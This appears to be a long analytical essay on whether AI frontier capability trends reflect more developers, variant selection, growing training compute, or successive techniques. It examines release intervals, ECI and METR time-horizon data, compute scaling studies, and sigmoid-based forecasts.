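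Improvement and growing numbers can produce identical records. Suppose that the number of competitors stays constant but their average ability rises by c each period. For the Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential upper tail of scale b, Krug finds that the probability of a record tends to 1 − e^(−c/b). This equals Yang's 1 − 1/a when c = b · ln a, which is also how much growing numbers raise the maximum of an exponential tail each period. In this case, nobody could tell from the best score in each period whether the field had more competitors or better ones.

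Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues faced this problem in *On the Records* (2017), which examines 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology. A model of independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of the series. Models with rising average ability or widening variation both fitted better, but were hard to tell apart. In theory, a record makes another one soon afterwards more likely if the average is rising, and less likely if the variation is widening. In practice, they point out, many datasets contain only the records and not the failed attempts. Their study of marathon running also found that record times alone can fail to show much of what is happening among the runners.

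The scores of models that set no records are therefore the best evidence of whether models in general are improving. Adding more models from the same distribution would not change the typical score. In Epoch's table, the median score rose by nearly 30 points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, so the distribution moved up. Part of this gain may come from Epoch scoring fewer very small models in the later period.

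Berdahl and colleagues also give an example of large numbers smoothing a trend. In a long-running experiment on bacterial evolution, growth rates improved at a regular pace, which they attribute partly to the very large populations. Beneficial mutations are rare, but with enough bacteria they happen regularly.

### Staggered releases

More developers also keep the frontier more up to date. A company's ability to build models improves between releases, but a chart records the improvement only when the company releases something. With steady progress, the average lag is

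lag = rate of progress × interval between releases / 2.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024. If a developer improves at this rate and releases a model every four months, its latest model matches the developer's ability at release but is 5 points behind by the next release, so the average lag is 2.5 points. If five equally good developers each release a model every four months on evenly spaced dates, a new model appears about every 24 days. The frontier then rises in steps of 1 point and lags the developers' ability by 0.5 points on average.

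Adding four developers raises the average level of the frontier by 2 points, but only once. Spread over three years, that gain would add 0.7 points a year to the slope during that time and nothing afterwards. The effect on smoothness is larger and lasts as long as the developers keep pace with one another. The frontier then rises by 1 point every few weeks, which looks almost like a straight line, instead of in plainly visible steps of 5 points every four months.

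This calculation assumes that the five developers are equally good. A developer whose ability is 3 points behind the leader's can take the record only if the leader's latest release is more than 0.2 years (about ten weeks) old. If the leader releases every six weeks, the follower never holds the record, however many models it releases. The benefit of staggering therefore depends on how many developers are close to the leader, and weak newcomers do not add to it.

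### Release intervals and changes of lead

Segreto reports that the average interval between flagship releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, 14 and 8 days in the following years. He calls this "largely a composition effect", because more companies began competing, but he also finds shorter intervals at individual companies. Release dates in Epoch's table provide a check. The count used here includes small models and dated revisions, and treats all models a developer released on the same day as one launch.

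| Average interval in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Segreto | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI, Epoch's table | 51 | 36 | 35 |
| Anthropic, Segreto | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic, Epoch's table | 84 | 66 | 35 |
| Google, Epoch's table | 61 | 31 | 40 |
| Seven developers, Segreto | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Seven developers, Epoch's table | 14 | 9 | 7 |

The two counts agree fairly well for 2026 but not for 2024. Segreto describes the interval between releases at the two leading companies as halving cleanly each year. For OpenAI, that pattern depends on which of its 2024 releases count as flagships. With revisions and smaller models included, its interval shortened by about a third and then stopped shrinking. Both counts show that Anthropic's interval shortened and that Google's widened in 2026.

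His explanation does not fit his numbers for the period since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the industry's interval became 3.6 times shorter, while OpenAI's became 2.9 times shorter and Anthropic's 4 times, so the existing companies' faster schedules can account for most of the change. Pooling explains why the industry's interval is a matter of days while each company's is about a month, but it has contributed less to the decline since 2024.

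Two rougher sources also suggest that record scores do not simply follow the number of releases. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) lists 223 releases from ten developers, 63 of them by OpenAI. It also cites a rolling average of the time between new benchmark leaders, which fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The venture investor Tunguz finds no trend in the major developers' release rate since November 2025 and reports a median of about three and a half months between large advances on another capability index.

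Releases may also be closer together because each one is a smaller improvement. Segreto notes that companies stopped saving their improvements for a yearly flagship and began to release minor updates, a switch they can make only once. If a developer improves by 15 points a year, the formula for the lag shows that cutting its release interval from 103 days to 35 raises the average level of its line by 1.4 points, but doesn't speed up its progress.

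Epoch AI reports that after GPT-4's year in the lead, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at a little over three months. Of the 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4 in Epoch's September table, OpenAI built 12, Anthropic 3 and Google 2. The lead passed from one company to another only 9 times, and in the other 8 cases one OpenAI model replaced another. The real frontier therefore differs noticeably from the ideal of five equal companies taking turns, and much of its regularity comes from OpenAI's frequent releases.

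### Choosing among variants and settings

The number of releases understates the number of attempts, because a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models using users' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site's operators allowed a few companies to test several variants privately and withhold the scores they did not want to publish. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

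In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the expected score by about 100 Arena points. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, since the best of ten is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 27 would be about 130 points above the mean, or 2 standard deviations. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the first few variants.

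Part of this advantage can be real. If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest score tends to pick a better model, which benefits users if the company releases it. If the variants are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, and picking the highest inflates the reported score without yielding a better model. When quality and chance contribute equally to the variance in scores, about half of the apparent gain is real. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use, in which case customers may not get even the real part of the gain.

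The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Their statistical argument does not depend on their motives. They recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. The expected best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit of three would by itself remove more than half of the advantage from 27 variants.

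The ECI uses a model's highest score across settings, which is a milder form of the same selection. Epoch's table of test results lists Claude Opus 4.6 under five settings, from no extended reasoning to the maximum. The highest setting will usually be best, and then taking the highest score is harmless. But if all five were equally good on some benchmark and chance typically moved each result by 2 percentage points, the highest score would overstate the model's ability by 2.3 points on average. The models of 2023 had no adjustable reasoning effort, so this bias probably affects newer models more and adds slightly to the slope.

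### Correcting for sample size and release frequency

Researchers can correct for the growing number of models by comparing samples of equal size. Epoch's table contains 31 models from the first half of 2024 and 41 from the first half of 2026. Drawing 31 of the 41 at random would lower the expected best score from 162.5 to 162.1. The drop is small because the number of models Epoch scores has grown much less than the number of releases Segreto counted.

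Another approach is to follow a statistic less extreme than the maximum. The table shows three statistics for the models released in each half-year.

| Period | Models | Best score | Average of best five | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 31 | 130.0 | 128.0 | 119.8 |
| Second half of 2024 | 31 | 142.7 | 136.9 | 127.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 33 | 147.5 | 146.3 | 139.6 |
| Second half of 2025 | 27 | 155.1 | 152.7 | 145.0 |
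| First half of 2026 | 41 | 162.5 | 159.8 | 149.4 |

Over the two years, the best score rose by 32.5 points, the average of the best five by 31.8 and the median by 29.5. The average of the best five rose more steadily than the best score. The best score rose by 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, and then by 4.8, while the average of the best five rose by 8.9 and then 9.4 over the same two periods.

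Averaging the best five scores reduces the influence of a single outlier, but the average still rises as the number of models grows. With an exponential tail, the score of the fifth-best of N models also rises as b · ln N. Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models has the same problem because it defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release, and ten models are a tenth of a field of 100 but a hundredth of a field of 1,000. A quantile, such as the median or the top tenth, does not rise just because the sample grows. However, the release of many small, cheap models lowers it, even if every serious contender has improved. Models of one family can also take several of the top places. The best five in the second half of 2025 came from only two companies, and limiting each company to one model would give a better picture of the field.

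Release frequency requires a different correction. If a chart holds each developer's score constant between releases, developers that release rarely look worse on most dates. Drawing straight lines between a developer's record scores removes this lag, assuming its ability rose steadily between them. This doesn't work after the latest release, because there is no later score to connect to. A company that has released nothing for six months may have stalled or may be about to release a much better model. Fitting a line to the scores of record models on their release dates, as Epoch does, also largely avoids the lag.

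Such fits are sensitive to errors in a few scores, because overestimating one model can prevent several later ones from counting as records. GPT-4 held the lead until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for each score was at least 6 points wide. If GPT-4 was actually ahead of Claude 3 Opus, it led until April 2024. In Epoch's July 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so it was not a record model. In the September table, it was 0.8 points ahead.

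Bootstrapping shows how much such errors matter. Epoch resamples its data 500 times, estimating all the scores again and fitting a new trend each time. It takes the middle 90% of the slopes as its interval for the rate of progress. When forecasting the next record, it also adds the scatter of the record models around each line. The method gives a fair idea of random error only if Epoch identifies the record models again in each sample, because which models set records is also uncertain.

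The highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, and bootstrapping does not remove this bias because each new sample also picks the highest score. In Epoch's September table, the four best models are within 1.5 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the four were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. GPT-4 had no close rivals at its release, so the bias was probably smaller then. One remedy is to use half of the benchmarks to pick the best model and the other half to estimate its score.

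## How growing compute and investment sustain the trend

The growing number of releases explains only a minor part of the frontier's rise, so most of it came from better models. The computing power developers use to train successive models has grown roughly exponentially. This growth should produce steady progress if each further gain requires a constant multiple of the computing power needed for the one before.

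### Exponential inputs and diminishing returns

Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training compute, C:

score = a + b · ln C.

If compute grows at a constant rate g, then ln C rises by g every year and the score rises by b · g, which is a straight line. Returns diminish, because each point takes the same percentage increase in compute and therefore ever more operations, but the growth in compute exactly makes up for this. If the time horizon H instead follows a power of compute,

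H = k · C^γ,

it grows exponentially at the rate γ · g.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Since 2024, frontier models have gained about 15 ECI points a year, which corresponds to eightfold annual growth in time horizons. If all of that gain is attributed to compute, the exponent γ relating time horizons to compute is ln 8 / ln 5, or about 1.3, and each ECI point takes 11% more compute than the last. The table applies the same relationship to slower growth in compute.

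| Growth in compute per year | ECI points per year | Growth in horizon per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 8.5 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2.2-fold | 7.5 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3.8 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| None | 0 | None | Never |

In the 2.2-fold row, compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, since 2.2 is the square root of 5. Horizons then grow about 2.8-fold a year, the square root of 8.

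This calculation ignores better training methods, better data and the computing power that models use while answering. It also assumes that the exponent stays constant, which is doubtful. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Since then, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year both before and after September 2024, so a tenfold increase accompanied a gain of about 20 points at the frontier and about 9 among models without reasoning. Growth in training compute cannot by itself explain this difference.

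Diminishing returns look harsher in percentages than in log-odds, which have no ceiling. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would bring it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. In log-odds, the first tenfold increase adds 0.48, the next 0.29 and the last three an average of 0.27 each. CSET also noted that record pass rates already exceeded these figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

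### Moore's law and rising research effort

Economists know this pattern from other technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) split a technology's growth rate into the number of researchers and the growth each one produces. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To calculate the effective number of researchers, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers.

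The number of researchers working to increase chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept growing at about 35% a year. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, density would have grown 18 times faster. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The steady growth described by Moore's law depended on a large and growing research effort.

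The size of the increase depends heavily on which companies the calculation includes. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, while other ways of counting the industry's research give factors between 8 and 26. Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so most of its increase reflects a small company becoming a large one. Using a young AI company's spending to measure the whole field's effort could exaggerate growth in the same way.

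Other economists had argued that total research grows through a composition effect, in which the economy makes more products while the research effort per product, and the growth it produces, stay constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual technologies, including chips and several crops, and found that effort had risen sharply within them too.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an economics think tank, objects to treating every doubling as the same amount of output. After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first, so it is unsurprising that it takes more researchers. The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their result still matters for a trend line because it indicates that constant effort would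 not have kept the line straight.

### How fast training compute has grown

The standard historical estimate for AI comes from an Epoch AI study of models up to May 2024. Epoch counts a model as notable if researchers cite it heavily, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it is historically important, or it has many users. Frontier models are again those in the top ten by training compute at release. For each company, Epoch used models that had at some point been among that company's ten largest releases.

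| Models | Growth in training compute per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, from 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at release, from 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| OpenAI, from 2017 | 5-fold | 3 to 10 |
| Google DeepMind, from 2012 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 |
| Meta, from 2015 | 7-fold | 5 to 10 |
| Notable language models, from 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

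The three companies' compute grew at least as fast as the field's, so the slope of the compute trend did not come from pooling developers. However, the intervals for OpenAI and Meta are too wide to rule out moderate differences in growth.

The figure of 9.5 for language models includes a composition effect. In 2017 the largest AI systems were not language models. As language models became popular, developers gave them a growing share of the largest computing budgets, until they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Suppose the largest training runs in a field grow fivefold a year and one type of model starts with 100 times less compute. If it catches up in three years, its compute must grow 23-fold a year. After that, its growth drops to the field's fivefold rate. Extending the earlier trend in language models would have projected this temporary catch-up growth into the future.

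The frontier figure also depends on which models are included. Epoch found that growth slowed around 2018. The slower rate is 4.2-fold a year if the fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems with unusually high training compute, and 3.3-fold if it includes them. As a check, Epoch projected compute growth forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would give 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations by GPT-4's release, and Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 falls within that range.

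More recent figures give a similar rate. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute among the five largest language models growing fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four- to sixfold). However, the data for the past two years are thin. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, five months after Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used only slightly less, at 4.6 × 10^26. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or it may have continued without companies disclosing enough to show it.

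When a developer gives no details, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. These estimates cannot be used as independent evidence that more compute caused the higher scores.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. OpenAI's capacity for developing new models grew more slowly than its total capacity in 2025, because the share it used to serve customers rose to about half.

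An older Epoch AI analysis of models from 2018 onwards splits the growth in training compute into three parts. Each year, developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, used 1.69 times as many of them and trained for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer training for 33%. The growth in training time must end soonest, since at that rate a 100-day run would grow to almost a year in three years.

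Only part of this growth comes from higher spending. According to the dashboard, training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. This is close to the dashboard's separate estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

### More money per model or more models

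Growing investment can pay for larger models or for more of them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, while the number of notable models with known training compute has grown by 18% a year since 2010. The number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by only 11% a year. If total spending at the frontier is roughly the number of models in this last group times the cost of the largest, higher spending per model accounts for more than nine-tenths of its growth on a logarithmic scale.

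The 11% yearly increase in contenders would also raise the record only slightly. If scores have an exponential tail with a scale of 2.8 to 5.7 ECI points, as those from early 2026 suggest, the increase would add 0.3 to 0.6 points a year to the expected best score.

The number of models trained with more than a given amount of compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *tracking large scale ai models* reports 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. Twelve companies built these models, and 19 of them came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

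Epoch AI projected that 10 models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later and more than 200 by 2030. Grok 3 was the first model known to exceed that threshold. In the projection, the number of notable models released each year only doubles over the four years, but the count above the threshold rises 20-fold because it is cumulative and because the threshold stays fixed while everyone's training runs grow. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3's level, as in Epoch's middle scenario, 10^26 operations will be about a ten-thousandth of the largest run by early 2030. Most of the models above the threshold will then be far from the frontier, so their number will be a poor measure of how many developers could set a record.

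### Progress at a fixed cost

Developers also spend more on running their models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest price available at the time. For the models offering the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Yet the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen if a small gain in score requires much more computation. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a new record score requires 100 times as much computation, reaching that score costs ten times as much as reaching the previous record did.

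Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how fast scores would have risen at a fixed cost. They fitted the log-odds of the score against time twice, with and without the cost of the run as a variable. The table gives the annual gain in log-odds. The best-value models are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value models at fixed cost | Record models |
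|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 |

Progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond but only 15% slower in mathematics. The software result, based on 13 data points, is too uncertain to show whether there was a difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers and does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

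The figure of one half applies to the best-value models, not the frontier. The record models on GPQA-Diamond improved by 1.00 a year, so the fixed-cost rate of 0.68 was about a third slower. When Gundlach and colleagues added the cost of the run to the fit for the record models alone, the rate stayed at 1.00. That fit had only seven data points, and date, cost and score all rose together, so we cannot tell from it how much of the frontier's progress depended on more expensive runs.

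A fixed cost per answer also does not mean a fixed level of investment. The developer of a cheap model from late 2025 may have trained it on the output of a much larger one, and probably used far more computing power than was available in early 2024. These results show what users with a constant budget gained while the industry's investment kept growing, not how fast models would have improved if investment had stopped growing.

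### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, address that question directly. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, A · C, where A is the efficiency of the training methods. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Improvement in methods then also depends on growing compute, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon, even if better methods account for much of past progress.

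To estimate the direct effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods were nearly the same. Horizons grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. The naive exponent of 1.3 is larger because it also includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same period.

Past growth in horizons then implies that training methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, though the 95% interval runs from 2 to 37. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found a similar rate, about threefold a year, from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate at which training itself has become more efficient.

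Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

There are hints in the data that extra compute helps less at larger scales. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence limited because it comes from two model families. Their claim of proportionality also rests on two trends that are straight lines over the same years, and OpenAI's staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year, would have given a third straight line.

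By this argument, if spending stopped growing, the trend would slow rather than end immediately, because chips would continue to improve and the old ones would still work. Suppose the computing power of the chips sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, Epoch's estimate since 2024, and spending then becomes constant while performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year. If no chips wear out, the total stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, before settling at about 1.5-fold. By the naive calculation, horizons would then double about every 16 months instead of every four. Developers could delay the slowdown by moving computing power from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues take training to be about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so this could replace at most 1.4 years of fivefold annual growth, and it would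 leave almost no compute for developing better methods.

A freeze in computing power itself would be much more severe. With E constant, the growth rate of efficiency falls from an initial g to g / (1 + β · g · t) after t years. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If λ is 1, the growth rate would halve within nine months, and horizons would grow only about 2.4-fold in five years, compared with 380-fold if they kept doubling every seven months. If λ is 0.5, they would grow 3.5-fold. With the figures for Moore's law and λ again at 1, the same formula gives about 15 years before growth halves. The faster slowdown in AI follows from the assumption that recent efficiency gains depended on very rapid growth in experiments.

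The weakest assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that computing power is the only input to research, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more of it. In an appendix they add human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%, as long as staff numbers keep growing at their usual pace. On the same estimate, if experimental compute stayed constant, research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to keep efficiency improving 3.5-fold a year. No company can hire that quickly, so this could happen only if AI systems did most of the research, and running those systems also requires computing power.

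Recent history is also evidence against a tight year-to-year link between compute growth and capability progress. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold per year after that, yet frontier capabilities improved faster from 2024. This is partly because leading developers took a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If both companies' computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

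Well before then, either their growth would have to slow towards that of the world's supply, or the supply would have to grow faster. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from there would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from around a trillion dollars in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

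## Whether successive techniques add up to an exponential

Growth in training compute does not explain why the frontier has risen faster since September 2024. One explanation is that the frontier reflects a succession of techniques. Each brings rapid gains and then levels off, but another takes over before the chart shows a pause. If so, no single technique follows the exponential, and the trend lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving.

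Airspeed records followed this pattern for decades. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how engineers went from propellers to turbojets and then to later engines as each type reached its limits. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

### A product of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to METR's time horizons. In their account, base models improved exponentially until about 2023 because developers used more data and larger models. Further scaling then became too expensive, and reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024, took over as the source of growth. Their formula for a model's horizon h is

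h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where d is the release date, b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without it) and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In their preferred version, b and r are both sigmoids, S-shaped curves based on σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A sigmoid rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, and then levels off.

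The formula multiplies the two capabilities instead of adding them, so reasoning lengthens the horizon by the same percentage whatever the base model's level. Ge and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. They concede that it needs much more testing.

They prove a theorem about a simpler product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

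f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Before time 0, f grows like e^(kx). Between time 0 and the last inflection, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²), and after that inflection it stays between 1/4 and 1. The proof can simplify each factor because a sigmoid is close to a plain exponential well before its inflection and close to 1 well after it. As a result, f behaves like the product of the factors that are still rising.

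The growth rate of f (the slope of its logarithm) is the sum of the contributions from each technique. Technique i contributes 1 − σ(x − iα), which is nearly 1 at the start, exactly 1/2 at the inflection and nearly 0 afterwards. The table shows an example with three techniques and α = 4.

| Time | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Total growth rate | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
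| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 81,000-fold |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 2,900-fold |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 56-fold |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2-fold |

On a logarithmic chart, this product is a straight line only until the first technique starts to level off. After that it bends downwards, and its growth rate falls by about one unit for each technique that saturates. Ge and colleagues describe progress as exponential until the final inflection but add that the rate decays before then, and the table shows how severe the decay is. To hold the rate at 3, a fourth technique would have to start contributing as the first levelled off, then a fifth as the second did, and so on.

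In the theorem's formula, technique 3 also contributes its full growth at time 0, long before its main effect, as if it had been improving before anyone invented it. The formula fitted to METR's data is more realistic in this respect, because the factor 1 + γ₂ · r equals 1 for models without reasoning and can never exceed 1 + γ₂. So a technique of this kind multiplies the horizon by a fixed amount in total.

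If each new technique eventually multiplies horizons by 16, or four doublings, and one arrives every two years, horizons double every six months on average. If techniques arrive every three years instead, the doubling time lengthens to nine months, and if they stop arriving, growth ends. Successive techniques can therefore add up to an exponential, but only if their effects are similar in size and they arrive at a steady pace, which the formula does not guarantee.

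### The fits to METR's data

Ge and colleagues used METR's results on its original 170 tasks for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A single sigmoid fitted to the models' time horizons had its inflection on 6 June 2025, implying that growth in minutes had already peaked. In the two-technique version, the inflection was on 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Only seven of the 15 models could reason, and the reasoning inflection is more than six months after the last of them was released.

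They compared five curves by their mean squared error. The last column gives the square root of that error, assuming horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

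Squared error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models, because their horizons are so much longer. A sigmoid with the reported inflection date and a ceiling of 210 minutes comes close to the single sigmoid's error of 27, yet it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 0.3 minutes, when METR's estimate was 5.4. That error, a factor of almost 20, adds about as much squared error as missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by 3%. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given factor counts equally for every model. Its exponential therefore gives up some accuracy on the latest models to fit the early ones better.

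In the last row of the table, the version with two exponentials has more than eight times the error of METR's single exponential. It should be able to do about as well, since setting γ₂ close to zero removes reasoning from the formula. It does worse because Ge and colleagues estimated the two-technique versions from the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, without trying to minimise the error in the table. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods as well as the shapes of the curves, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

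All these errors are also in-sample: each curve is tested on the same points it was fitted to. This favours flexible curves, which can fit random variation in addition to the trend. METR's exponential has two adjustable constants, the single sigmoid has three, and the two-sigmoid version has six, all fitted to only 15 horizons. A low in-sample error is therefore weak evidence that a curve will predict the next model well.

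### The forecasts against later models

The single sigmoid implies a low ceiling. METR estimated horizons of 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 that July, so horizons were around 100 minutes at the inflection. The ceiling is twice that, or about three and a half hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same older set of tasks. That is above the ceiling, although the ceiling falls within the estimate's confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

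Later models had much longer time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements beyond that unreliable with its current tasks.

The two-technique version allows for more growth. According to Ge and colleagues, its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. An exponential fitted to METR's old estimates for the same 15 models reaches about 4.3 hours in early June 2026. In the two-technique version, reasoning is at half its final strength at that point, so if base capability has nearly levelled off, the horizon can at most double, to roughly nine hours.

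The exponential did no better on Claude Opus 4.6. The same straight line gives 2.8 hours for February 2026, and both versions with a ceiling give about three. METR's measurement was about four times as high as any of these forecasts. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, ahead of official projections of birth rates and solar power. The criticism of the single sigmoid is fair, but a seven-month doubling time also gave a forecast that was far too low.

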